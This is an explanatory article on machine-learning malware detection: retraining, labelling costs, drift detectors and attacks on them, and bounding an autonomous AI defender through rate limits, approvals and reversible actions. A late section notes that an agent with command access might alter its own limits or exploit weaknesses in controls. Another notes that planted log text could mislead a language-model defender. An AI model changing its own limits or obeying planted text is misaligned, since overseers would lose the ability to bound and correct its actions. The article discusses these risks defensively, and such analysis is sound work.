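Regular retraining can keep a detector useful for years. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. A detector trained on the first three months and never updated got steadily worse, while one retrained every month on the previous three months kept a high F1 score throughout.

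Chen and colleagues found that also updating the list of features made almost no difference. The 20,000 features chosen in early 2015 still worked in late 2021, even though only about 2,100 of them appeared in any recent app. However, the researchers assumed plentiful labels and describe the result as an upper bound. Updating the features began to matter in a further test with less accurate labels.

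Labelling takes a lot of time because a person may have to study each file. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling 0.01% of a million web samples a day, or 100 samples, would keep analysts busy for eight hours, at about five minutes per sample. Barbero and colleagues cite a similar estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

Active learning directs this effort to where it should help most. The software picks the items that seem least familiar or on which the model is least certain, experts label them, and the developers add them to the training data. However, malware that looks familiar and harmless will seldom reach an expert. A team could also label some items at random, but in the earlier example of a company with 10 million events a day, only about one in two million of the events without an alarm was malicious. A team that labelled 80 of these events a day would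 take about 68 years, on average, to find a malicious one.

### Rules written by a language model

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid retraining by using a language model to write detection rules. They ran Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and gave the reports to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each malicious program in the first month of data, the model picked out suspicious behaviour and wrote rules to detect it.

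The model produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. Saul and colleagues then discarded any rule that failed to run properly or that flagged one of 7,006 harmless programs from the same month, which left 8,648. This check was essential because Gemini wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 harmless programs when it judged them directly from their reports.

The rule system groups similar rules so that several versions of one rule count only once. If more than six groups match a new program, the system classifies it as malicious, and if none match, it classifies it as harmless. If one to six match, the system abstains and the language model reads the report. Trident itself takes a majority vote among the rule system, the language model and a standard static detector.

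| Detector | Malware caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static detector without updates | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static detector with monthly updates | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident without updates | 96.4% | 0.03% |

After a year, the static detector's F1 score had fallen from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was still 0.975. The saving in labels could be large, because the later months of data contain about 6,600 programs each, and a team labelling 80 a day would need 83 days to label one month's programs.

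The comparison has a flaw that Kan and colleagues' first rule was meant to prevent. The programs date from 2019 and 2020, and Google trained Gemini years later, on material that may well have included descriptions of the same malware. The language model may therefore have recognised some attacks that would have been new at the time. A test on malware newer than the language model would show how much of the advantage remains. Trident also has to run each program in a sandbox, which takes longer than reading features from the file.

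### The load on analysts

Someone has to deal with each abstention. The 26 apps a day in Barbero and colleagues' test are well within the daily capacity of 80, but only because the collection is so small. If a company received 100,000 files a day and its system abstained at the same rate, staff would have nearly 19,000 to deal with each day.

Even without drift, the 5% rule could abstain on up to 500,000 familiar events a day in a system that handles 10 million. A stricter threshold reduces this number but lets more unfamiliar events through. It also needs more calibration data. The smallest possible $p$ with $n$ calibration items is $1/(n+1)$, so a rule that abstains on one familiar event in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 items.

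The item doesn't always have to go to a person. For suspected fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest making the owner prove their identity if the detector flags the account with high confidence, but only solve a simple puzzle at the next login if the result is doubtful. A security product could similarly run a doubtful file in a sandbox before asking an analyst. This works if the next check is more accurate on that item. Kaya and colleagues found that abstention did not close the gap between sandboxes and endpoints, the computers people ordinarily use.

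### When retraining adds errors

A retrained detector can fix more mistakes than it introduces and still harm customers. Suppose a new version catches 300 malicious files that the old one missed but blocks 100 harmless programs that the old one allowed. Its overall score may improve even as customers lose software they depend on. Such changes are hard to foresee because of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, but a team can find many of them by running both versions on the same recent files and examining every verdict that differs.

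Retraining without human labels is riskier. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that Barbero and colleagues tested, updates itself by treating its own verdicts as correct labels. Its performance held steady for 20 months. In the last four months of the test, wrong verdicts entered the training data and produced a worse model, which led to more wrong verdicts. DroidEvolver checks for drifting apps, but the check rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the check compared new apps with too small a sample of old ones.

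Attackers can also try to corrupt the new training data, which is called poisoning. Many defenders collect files from services that anyone can upload to, including attackers. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe a similar risk in an industrial plant, where an intruder who controls some sensors could alter the readings slowly enough for the monitoring system to accept each change as normal. The system would then learn to treat the false readings as normal.

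### Attacks on the drift detector

A drift detector is usually a learned model too, so an attacker may try to fool it along with the classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, University of Toronto) tests this combination on Windows and Android data. Each month, people inspect a limited number of the files that the detector ranks as most unfamiliar and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier passes the file and the drift detector doesn't select it for inspection.

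Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a small part of the training data and could build substitute models from it, but had no direct access to the real models. They tested evasion and poisoning attacks against two drift detectors, one of them Transcendent.

The two-part defence sometimes worked better against stronger attacks. Larger changes to a file generally made the classifier easier to fool, but they could also make the file so unfamiliar that the drift detector selected it. Adding more poisoned files could backfire in a similar way. These effects varied with the design of the drift detector and how the attacker prepared the changes. An attacker who took the drift detector into account could do better than one who targeted only the classifier. A drift detector can therefore make evasion harder, but a team shouldn't assume that it will detect an attacker who has planned for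 it.

Some defenders have designed drift detectors with such attackers in mind. Kuppa and Le-Khac's method compares a new item with individual past examples and also compares groups of items with each class as a whole, because an attacker may make each item look plausible while the items together still form an unusual pattern. They report good results on network intrusion data under attacks that they designed. Later attackers may do better, as Arp and colleagues found they did against other defences.

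### Features that last

Even a good alarm responds only after something has changed. The attacker chooses when to change tactics, so the defender is always reacting. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that when developers wait to detect drift before retraining, every model is already out of date by the time they replace it.

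One proposal is to choose stable features before training. Its measure of stability combines how much a feature changes from one period to the next with how far it has moved from its starting point, so that slow drift in one direction counts as instability. Many of the candidate features describe who communicates with whom on the network. A port scan, for example, has to probe many ports or machines to be useful, whatever software the attacker runs.

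On recorded internet traffic, detectors with the selected features scored 0.60 in the last test period on Michel and colleagues' own measure of how well detection lasts, compared with 0.38 for standard traffic features. A score of 0.60 is still a substantial decline if a perfect detector would score 1, and attackers could later alter features that have been stable so far. But longer-lasting features could make retraining less urgent, and the result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a small part of an old feature list remained useful for almost seven years.

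## The case for limiting what the system may do

An organisation that can't bound a model's errors may still be able to bound their consequences. Suppose an autonomous defender isolates computers from the network when it classifies them as under an attacker's control, and it may isolate at most 10 in any hour. Suppose also that staff notice a mistake and stop the defender within two hours of the first wrong isolation, and that reconnecting the computers takes another 30 minutes. At most 20 computers then go offline, none for more than two and a half hours, so the mistake causes at most 50 computer-hours of downtime. This bound is the same whether the mistake came from unfamiliar software, a fault that testing missed, or something an attacker planted to deceive the model.

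With a limit of $r$ computers an hour, $d$ whole hours to notice a mistake and $v$ hours to reverse it, the number of computers $N$ and the computer-hours lost $H$ satisfy

$$N\le rd,\qquad H\le rd\,(d+v)$$

Halving the hourly limit would halve the downtime to 25 computer-hours, but halving the time it takes to notice the problem would cut it to 15, because during a longer delay more computers go offline and each one stays offline longer. A phone number for people to report that their computers have stopped working might therefore help more than a stricter limit.

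The bound depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the software resets its count at the top of each hour, the defender could isolate ten computers at 9:59, ten at 10:00 and ten at 11:00, for a total of 30 before staff notice at 11:59. If one technician has to reconnect 20 computers one after another, at 30 minutes each, total downtime could rise to 135 computer-hours. The bound also counts all computers equally, though losing the payroll server for an hour may do more harm than losing 20 laptops for a day.

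Official advice on systems built around language models is similar. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and five agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tell organisations to assume that such systems may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies also advise using these systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out isolating an important server.

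Researchers disagree about how much freedom an AI defender should have. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a roadmap for taking these systems from the laboratory into use. Experts differed on which tasks to give the agents and where to set their operational boundaries, according to *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a one-page digest from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

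### Where the bounds come from

Narrow permissions limit what a defender can act on. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) adapt the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where it means the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version for cyber defence specifies the assets, times, kinds of data and defensive actions that an organisation has authorised. In their worked example, the defender may isolate computers that don't run live services, but needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing ones. If it lacks up-to-date information about maintenance work, it can only recommend isolation. It may never cancel every login in the organisation.

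Another option is to build several defenders, each with one narrow job. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind, in which each agent has fewer possible actions and is simpler to train. A military design in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) allowed an agent to take destructive actions only on the computer it ran on. But a limit on each copy doesn't bound the total damage if the same fault strikes every copy at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage, so the hourly limit has to cover all the copies together.

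Reversible actions, such as quarantining a suspicious file instead of deleting it, keep the damage from a mistake short. Kang and colleagues want an organisation to rehearse each reversal, and to suspend the defender's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes longer than the time allowed. The 30 minutes in the calculation above is only a guess until somebody has tried the reversal. Some effects of a reversible action are still permanent, such as the loss of customers who went elsewhere while a shop's server was disconnected.

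Staged release limits how many computers a new version can harm before anyone knows it is faulty. Suppose a company installs a new version of its defender on 50 of its 5,000 computers, and software restores the old version if the new one isolates any computer wrongly. If the fault would affect 2% of computers, the chance that it affects none of the 50 and passes the first stage is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. In a second stage of 500 computers, that chance falls to about one in 24,000. The rollback also needs a reliable signal. Software can easily detect crashes, but it can't distinguish a wrong isolation from a right one until somebody investigates.

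An organisation can also increase an AI defender's autonomy in stages. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first, then adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

The system should need human approval for steps that are hard to reverse or would do a lot of harm. In joint guidance, Australia's ASD's ACSC and five other agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, because an attacker who had misled the agent could use it to destroy evidence.

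### Four ways to get one command wrong

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for working out which limits a system needs. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, even if every component works as designed. The six agencies recommend STPA for agentic AI because the risks often come from interactions between components. The table applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe command to the command "isolate this computer".

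| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The defender leaves an infected laptop connected, and the attacker reaches the file server | Another tool or a person reviews serious alerts on which the defender took no action |
| Given when harmful | The defender isolates a healthy payroll server | Two people approve any action on that server |
| Given too early or too late | The defender isolates a laptop before recording which server the malware contacts, or after the data has gone | The defender saves a record first, within a fixed time |
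| Stopped too soon or kept too long | The defender reconnects a laptop that still has malware on it, or leaves a clean one offline all weekend | A laptop needs a clean scan before reconnection, and someone reviews every isolation after four hours |

The bound of 50 computer-hours covers only healthy computers that the defender isolates or keeps isolated. The other errors in the table help the attacker, and safeguards against one error can cause another. Requiring approval protects the payroll server from needless isolation but also delays isolation when it is necessary. If isolation expired automatically, no clean laptop would stay offline all weekend, but malware that remained inactive long enough would regain its connection. STPA helps analysts notice such conflicts, but it doesn't estimate how likely each error is, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances that would cause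 it.

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of harmful isolation. A defender detects a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, and cuts the server off. The program is actually carrying out an approved migration. The logs are complete, staff can override the defender in time, and the rollback works, but customers still lose the service for a while. The missing safeguard is an entry for the migration in the defender's list of authorised conditions.

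### A format check before any action

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a limit on what a language model could make a network do. When an alert arrives, the model searches a restricted set of logs and must finish with a fixed-format report of whether it has confirmed an attack and which destination to block. Ordinary software checks that the required fields are present and hold the right types of value, and that the requested action is on an approved list. A report that fails any of these checks has no effect on the network.

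The test used a small simulated company and an imitation of an attack by the ransomware group DarkSide. One agent looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's server, and another looked for data leaving the company. Each agent ran three times with each of three language models, for 18 trials in total.

Thirteen trials ended in a validated block, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. In those trials, the attacker got no further than the first computer and stole nothing. In four other trials, the software rejected the model's answer because it contained no report in the required format. In the remaining trial, the model's report was valid but did not confirm an attack. The attack ran to completion in all five trials without a block, infecting seven computers and stealing four files.

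GPT-5.2 blocked the attack in all six of its trials, while the older GPT-4o-mini blocked it in two of six. In one of the rejected trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written eight reports during its investigation but did not include one in its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues chose not to act on earlier reports because the model's conclusions might have changed since it wrote them.

Eighteen trials can show very little about how often this would work. If the trials were independent, 13 successes would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 47% to 90%. Barbieri and colleagues say their counts don't support even that interval, because the trials repeated a single attack scenario. All 13 blocks hit the attacker's server, but even if the blocks were independent, that result would be consistent with hitting the wrong target up to about a fifth of the time. None of the trials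 used harmless activity alone, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. It also had no comparison without the format check, so it can't show whether the check made the outcome better or worse.

Another 18 attempted runs never reached the agent because the model providers rejected the requests. Barbieri and colleagues reasonably left these out of a test of the agents, but in real use, a defender that can't reach its model does nothing.

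A well-formed action can still be wrong. In one successful trial, a network address was receiving monitoring data on one port and the attacker's traffic on another. The model picked the right port. If it had picked the other, its report would have passed the same checks, and the block would have cut off the company's own monitoring. Barbieri and colleagues want to add a live check that the target appears in the logs the model searched, but this check would not have caught the error, because the monitoring port appeared in those logs too.

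The check limits the mistakes the system can make. An attacker might plant text in the logs to mislead the model, but in this design a misled model can only request an action on the approved list. If blocking is the only action on the list, the worst outcome is that the system blocks the wrong target or fails to block anything.

### When the attacker is faster than the limit

Limits on a defender slow down its correct actions as well as its mistakes. Suppose malware doubles the number of infected computers every ten minutes, and the defender first notices it when 16 are infected. It isolates ten, which is its hourly limit. By the time it can act again, the other six could have become 384. An attacker who knew about the limit could also use it up by setting off ten false alarms just before the real attack.

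Waiting for a person to decide slows the defence. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that attackers using AI agents can get from their first foothold to stealing data in minutes. It quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Attackers don't have to be so careful. All of the offensive systems covered by *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) could carry out at least some actions by themselves, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones, which their developers generally restricted to lower-risk tasks.

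The need to respond quickly is a stronger objection to requiring human approval than to setting limits beforehand. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), an overview of a book on the subject, argues that human intervention while an agent is operating may increase the harm, and suggests setting rules in advance to constrain its actions. A list of permitted actions doesn't delay the agent as long as it includes the right action.

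A company could also let the limits widen in an emergency. Kang and colleagues would allow a defender to isolate a normally protected server if there were strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that nobody had tampered with the system. This reduces the delay, but it makes the limit depend partly on the judgement it was supposed to restrict. The mass renaming in their migration example might well count as a strong sign of ransomware. A safer version would set a second, fixed limit for emergencies, say 50 computers an hour, so that the company could still calculate the worst case.

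### Approval as a routine

Approval also works less well as the number of requests grows. An analyst who spends two minutes on each of 200 daily requests needs six hours and 40 minutes. If the AI defender is right 99% of the time, two of those requests are wrong. The analyst therefore has an incentive to approve everything unread, which would be correct 99% of the time and save most of the day. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article that gives no measurements, calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability".

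Kang and colleagues say that a person counts as oversight only if they can understand an action and override it in time. But their example audit checks only how quickly people respond and, for the most serious actions, whether two people approved. Two analysts who clicked "approve" without reading would pass. An organisation could learn more by inserting some deliberately wrong requests, with the actions disabled, and counting how many the analysts reject.

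The better remedy is to ask for approval less often. If the rate limit and rehearsed reversals handle ordinary isolations, only a few irreversible steps a day might need approval, and an analyst could spend half an hour on each. Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request. The six agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the decision to a person. Stopping is the cautious choice for most software, but a defensive agent that stops leaves the attack running, as happened with the four rejected reports in the PocketAgents experiment.

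### Attacks that the defender misses

The harm from an attack that the defender fails to notice can be bounded by limits on the network, but not by limits on the defender's own actions. If a company divides its network into segments of 40 computers and blocks unnecessary traffic between them, a missed intrusion should stay within 40 computers as long as the barriers hold. This applies the reasoning from the isolation example to the attacker, and it requires no assumption about the model's accuracy.

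Roth argues for "defensive minimalism", in which an organisation must justify every open port, plug-in and long-lived password it keeps. The NCSC also puts such basic measures first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency expects AI defence to become the best answer to AI-driven attacks, but says these programmes will take time to mature. The agency found that current attack tools mostly exploit easy openings such as default passwords and misconfigured systems, which a company can close without predicting anything.

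Even in a segmented network, some of the remaining harm can't be reversed. A company can rebuild 40 computers in a few days, but it can't get back a secret that somebody has copied. To bound how much data could be stolen, it would have to limit what each segment stores.

### Limits are software too

The code that enforces a limit can fail like any other program. Suppose a company runs its defender on three servers for reliability, and each server keeps its own count. A limit of 10 isolations an hour then allows up to 30. If the count is stored only in memory, restarting a server resets it to zero. And if reconnecting an isolated computer requires sending it a command over the network, the isolation may block that command.

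These faults are much easier to find than faults in a learned model. A counter has few variables and a clear definition of the right answer, so it can be tested with the combinatorial methods that suit ordinary software, although testers still have to include the restart and the second server. A formal proof may also be practical. This is the main reason to trust the limit more than the model behind it.

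The calculation also assumes that the model can't change its own limits. A file classifier has no means of doing so, but an agent that runs commands might. According to Turner, the NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, and advises using several layers of isolation and checking them regularly. The agency also says that operators should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping the program. The six-agency guidance would forbid agents to change their own privileges and prevent them from writing to the logs. Keeping an agent separate from its controls is harder in cyber defence than in most other uses, because the agent may need administrator rights on many computers. If one of those computers runs the limiter, the agent may be able to change it,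 so the bound of 50 computer-hours is no longer guaranteed.

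## Whether test scores hold in the field

Supporters of better testing expect a careful test to predict how a detector will perform on customers' computers. People who would rather monitor a detector or limit what it can do doubt this, because a test can follow every accepted rule and still use files unlike those on customers' computers. The most direct evidence comes from records of what programs did on those computers.

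### From the sandbox to the endpoint

Kaya and colleagues posted their study in 2024, and SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, later accepted it. They analysed about a million traces from 26,000 programs, about 900 of which were malware. An anti-malware company had recorded the traces on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The customers were running the programs in normal use, after the company's earlier checks had failed to classify them.

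Most research on behavioural detectors uses sandbox traces rather than endpoint traces, because only a company with many customers can easily collect the latter. For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three published types of detector on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives approximate results, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for the type that did best at endpoints.

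| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% |
| Sandbox, with the best fixes | Endpoint | 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% |
| Endpoint, with the best fixes | Endpoint | 52% |

The endpoint test contained about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 harmless ones. A detector that catches 17% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless programs raises about 68 correct alarms and 81 false ones.

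Even 17% is an overestimate. The researchers had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing between versions of a detector, so they averaged the results of the 20 versions that did best on the endpoint test itself. A developer with only one sandbox would have to choose by sandbox score, and when the researchers did that, the detector caught 11% of the malware at endpoints.

### Why the scores fell

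Part of the drop occurs because other layers of the product remove the easy files before they reach the detector. To measure this, Kaya and colleagues redrew the sandbox test so that each malware family had the same share as in the endpoint test. The detector still trained and ran on sandbox traces, but its true-positive rate fell from 93% to 63%. Malware from no known family made up 24% of the endpoint malware and 5% of the sandbox malware, and the detector caught 38% of it even in the sandbox. The true effect could be larger, because files from the same family may be harder to detect in the endpoint test than in the sandbox test.

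The harmless programs in the endpoint test were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of them came from Microsoft, and almost all of these were updates to its antivirus software. These updates change sensitive parts of a computer, and the endpoint-trained detector gave them more than twice the average suspicion score for harmless programs.

Researchers often make their tests easier by discarding files on which antivirus products disagree. If Kaya and colleagues had left out every program that one to 19 products flagged, their endpoint test would have shrunk by 28% and the endpoint-trained detector's true-positive rate would have risen from 49% to 67%.

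Programs also behave differently on different machines. The researchers compared traces by compressing them together, since two similar traces take up little more space than one. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means unrelated. Traces from the Opera web browser were 0.05 apart on average within one sandbox but 0.69 apart between endpoints. The Roblox game launcher downloaded files or started a game, depending on what the user clicked. It never started a game in either sandbox, so a detector trained on sandbox traces had no example of this ordinary behaviour.

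Detectors trained on sandbox traces learned some spurious patterns. In one sandbox, a file connected with the Sogou web browser appeared in the traces of 9% of programs, all of them malicious. It seems to have been there because of software on the sandbox machine. The file was absent from the other sandbox, and the few endpoint programs whose traces included it were harmless. The researchers found more than 100 such artefacts. Detectors also learned that very short traces were suspicious, because some malware stops early when it recognises a sandbox. At endpoints, short traces were no more likely than long ones to come from malware.

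The mix of files therefore accounts for about 30 points of the fall from 93% to 17%, and the move from sandbox to endpoint accounts for the other 46. Training on endpoint traces recovers about 33 of those 46 points. Kaya and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to variation between endpoints, but a shortage of examples may also have contributed, because the endpoint training set had only about 500 malicious programs, compared with 46,400 from the larger sandbox.

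### What abstention and retraining recovered

Letting the detector abstain did not close the gap. The researchers added a method called ReAct, which scores how much a trace differs from the training data, and set it to reject 15% of ordinary sandbox traces. At endpoints, it rejected 68% of the malicious traces and 46% of the harmless ones. Among the traces ReAct kept, the detector caught 26% of the malware, or about 8% of all the malware in the test. Conformal evaluation might have done better, but the researchers didn't test it.

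Some changes to the training helped slightly. For the sandbox-trained detector, training on the mix of malware families found at endpoints raised the true-positive rate from 17% to 20%. Giving every family equal weight lowered it to 16%, perhaps because there were over 600 families and many family labels were unreliable. For the endpoint-trained detector, the researchers replaced the labels "harmless" and "malicious" with intermediate values when antivirus products disagreed. They also trained both detectors to treat two traces of the same program alike, even if the traces came from different machines. This method, meant to make the detectors ignore artefacts of any one machine, added one or two points.

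### How far the 2018 data go

The endpoint data are old, come from one company's customers and include only about 900 malicious programs. They cover only Windows and leave out network activity. Kaya and colleagues argue that their findings still apply because they studied the gap between sandboxes and endpoints, not the threats of 2018. This argument is convincing for the causes of the gap, since sandboxes still differ from office computers, but less convincing for its size, which may have changed as products and malware did.

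A security company with more data might also do better. Training on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint data gave true-positive rates of 35%, 41% and 46%. If each further doubling added 5.5 percentage points, reaching 95% would take about nine doublings, or roughly 500 times as much data. The researchers doubt that more data alone would close the gap, and gains usually shrink as data grow, but three measurements are too few to be sure.

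The test was too easy in one respect, because the detectors received each program's whole trace. A product should stop ransomware before it finishes encrypting files, when there is less evidence.

A product can catch most malicious files even if its last layer scores low. Suppose the earlier layers stop 9,500 of 10,000 malicious files. If the behavioural layer catches 95% of the other 500, as it did in the sandbox, the product misses 25. If it catches 49%, the product misses 255. The overall detection rate falls only from 99.75% to 97.45%, but customers suffer about ten times as many infections as the sandbox score led them to expect.

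The study is strong evidence against relying on the usual sandbox test, but it doesn't show that testing can't work. The endpoint measurement was itself a test, and a company with the right data could have run it before selling the product.

### Two datasets that obey the same rules

Test scores can disagree even when researchers follow good practice. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Theo Chow and colleagues ran five Android malware detectors on two published collections, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Both collections follow the TESSERACT rules on dates and realistic malware shares. Barbero and colleagues tested their abstention method on Transcendent. Chow's team later built a third collection from Google Play apps of 2021 to 2023. The table gives the area under time for F1, averaged over tests in which each detector was trained on one year's data and tested on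 the next year's.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent | Google Play, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| HCC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Every detector scored at least 0.16 higher on the APIGraph dataset than on the Transcendent dataset. New malware families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent. APIGraph showed no clear trend, so its later apps may have been more familiar to the detectors. Chow and colleagues traced such differences to five choices that the existing rules leave open.

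The choice of app market had the largest effect. The researchers trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from other markets, and it scored 0.90 on test apps split the same way. When they swapped the markets in the test, the score fell to 0.08. A detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.18, since a tenth of the test apps were malicious. Drebin had largely learned to recognise the market, as in Arp and colleagues' experiment. APIGraph has a similar imbalance. Almost all of its harmless apps are available on Google Play, and 82% of its malware comes from a repository called VirusShare.

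The market an app comes from affects detection scores even without this imbalance. When Drebin was trained on harmless and malicious apps from Google Play, it scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other markets. The researchers therefore recommend taking harmless and malicious apps from the same market and reporting a separate score for each market.

The cut-off for calling an app malicious also affects which apps enter the test. APIGraph required 15 antivirus products to flag an app, while Transcendent required four. The higher cut-off had little direct effect on the mix of malware families, but it drew more of the malware from particular app markets. It also kept 14% of the apps, compared with 44% for the lower cut-off, that the researchers counted as malware in AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps.

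Dates are another problem. An app's internal date is easy to fake, and old malware often returns years later. When the researchers applied Transcendent's procedure to the 2019 and 2025 versions of the archive, they got different mixtures of malware families for the same years. The date an app first reached VirusTotal was a poor substitute for its release date. For malware from 2023, it matched Google Play's release dates no better than random later dates did. The researchers recommend using the market's own release date.

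Finally, the chosen size of the collection affects the mixture. The researchers calculated that a collection representing every month from 2014 to 2018, with 10% malware throughout, needs about 390,000 apps. Both published collections are much smaller.

### Temporal luck

Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for the advantage that a detector can get from the particular years in a test. These are two detectors' results on Transcendent:

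| Training year | Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Drebin would look far better in a test on 2017 data alone and worse in a test on 2018 data alone, even though both tests would obey the rules.

The researchers therefore average the results over a moving window, which gives Drebin a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and DeepDrebin 0.68 with 0.11. They prefer Drebin for its slightly higher mean and steadier results. The steadiness is a reasonable argument, but a difference of 0.02 over four years means little when the yearly gap ranged from 0.27 in Drebin's favour to 0.18 in DeepDrebin's.

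Averaging makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make the next year's score much easier to predict. At the end of 2016, a developer who knew that DeepDrebin had scored 0.66 and 0.72 might have expected about 0.7 for 2017, but the result was 0.52.

The version of *Beyond the TESSERACT* dated 23 January 2026 mainly covers how to build a trustworthy dataset. Chow and colleagues surveyed earlier Android datasets and found that 95% went against at least three of the paper's recommendations. Fixing these mistakes doesn't make a test equivalent to a field trial, because their own newer dataset still relies on VirusTotal for labels and on the old estimate that 10% of apps are malware.

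### Windows detectors on unfamiliar collections

Detectors of Windows malware have a similar problem. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained detectors on two public datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, and tested them on four others that use the same 2,381 features. The table gives results for the detector that did best on held-out files from the training datasets. It consists of two sets of decision trees that vote, and it uses the 384 most informative features.

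| Test files | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held out | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in use in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO, malware built with attack-testing tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M, files from about 2017 to 2019 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS, deliberately disguised files from 2022 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Age alone can't explain these results. The detector did well on TRITIUM, whose files are newer than its training data, and badly on SOREL-20M, which covers some of the same years as that data. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drops in score to disguised files and to differences in the files' source and date. A drop this large could also occur if the datasets' makers extracted the features differently, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the cause was this or a real difference between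 the files.

Adding the disguised files to the training data didn't produce a detector that worked on every dataset. The retrained version still caught 96% of the malware in TRITIUM, but its detection rate on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6%. A team that trained on ERMDS to fix a detector's weakness against disguised malware could therefore have made it much worse on other files. The team would have had little warning, because the score on the held-out test fell by less than a point.

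The choice of measure could also hide the problem. On ERMDS, the original detector had an F1 score of 84% but ranked malicious files above harmless ones only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers had calculated F1 at the threshold that maximised it, regardless of how many false alarms resulted.

Many detectors may succeed on familiar datasets because a few features largely determine their results. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, report that dominant features bias results across malware datasets, and that very simple models provide a valuable comparison. One of their baselines, 1R, uses only one feature to make its decision. If such a rule nearly matches a complex detector, the test score may mainly reflect how the files were collected.

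### When mail filters failed

Security companies seldom publish field error rates, but customers notice when a filter blocks their mail. For about 50 hours in April 2025, a learned model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, marked genuine messages as spam. The error affected messages with links to Adobe's sites most. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft attributed the error to the messages' similarity to real spam.

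Microsoft's security software also flagged genuine links to documents stored with Adobe, and people began submitting many more of those links to ANY.RUN, a service for analysing suspicious files. According to ANY.RUN, its users uploaded more than a thousand documents containing sensitive information from hundreds of companies. The service made the analyses private to stop the leak. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this consequence of the mistake.

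In another incident in 2025, an error in a machine-learning model led Exchange Online to mark mail from Gmail addresses as spam, according to Clickx's *Exchange Online in Outlook markeert e-mails onterecht als phishing*.

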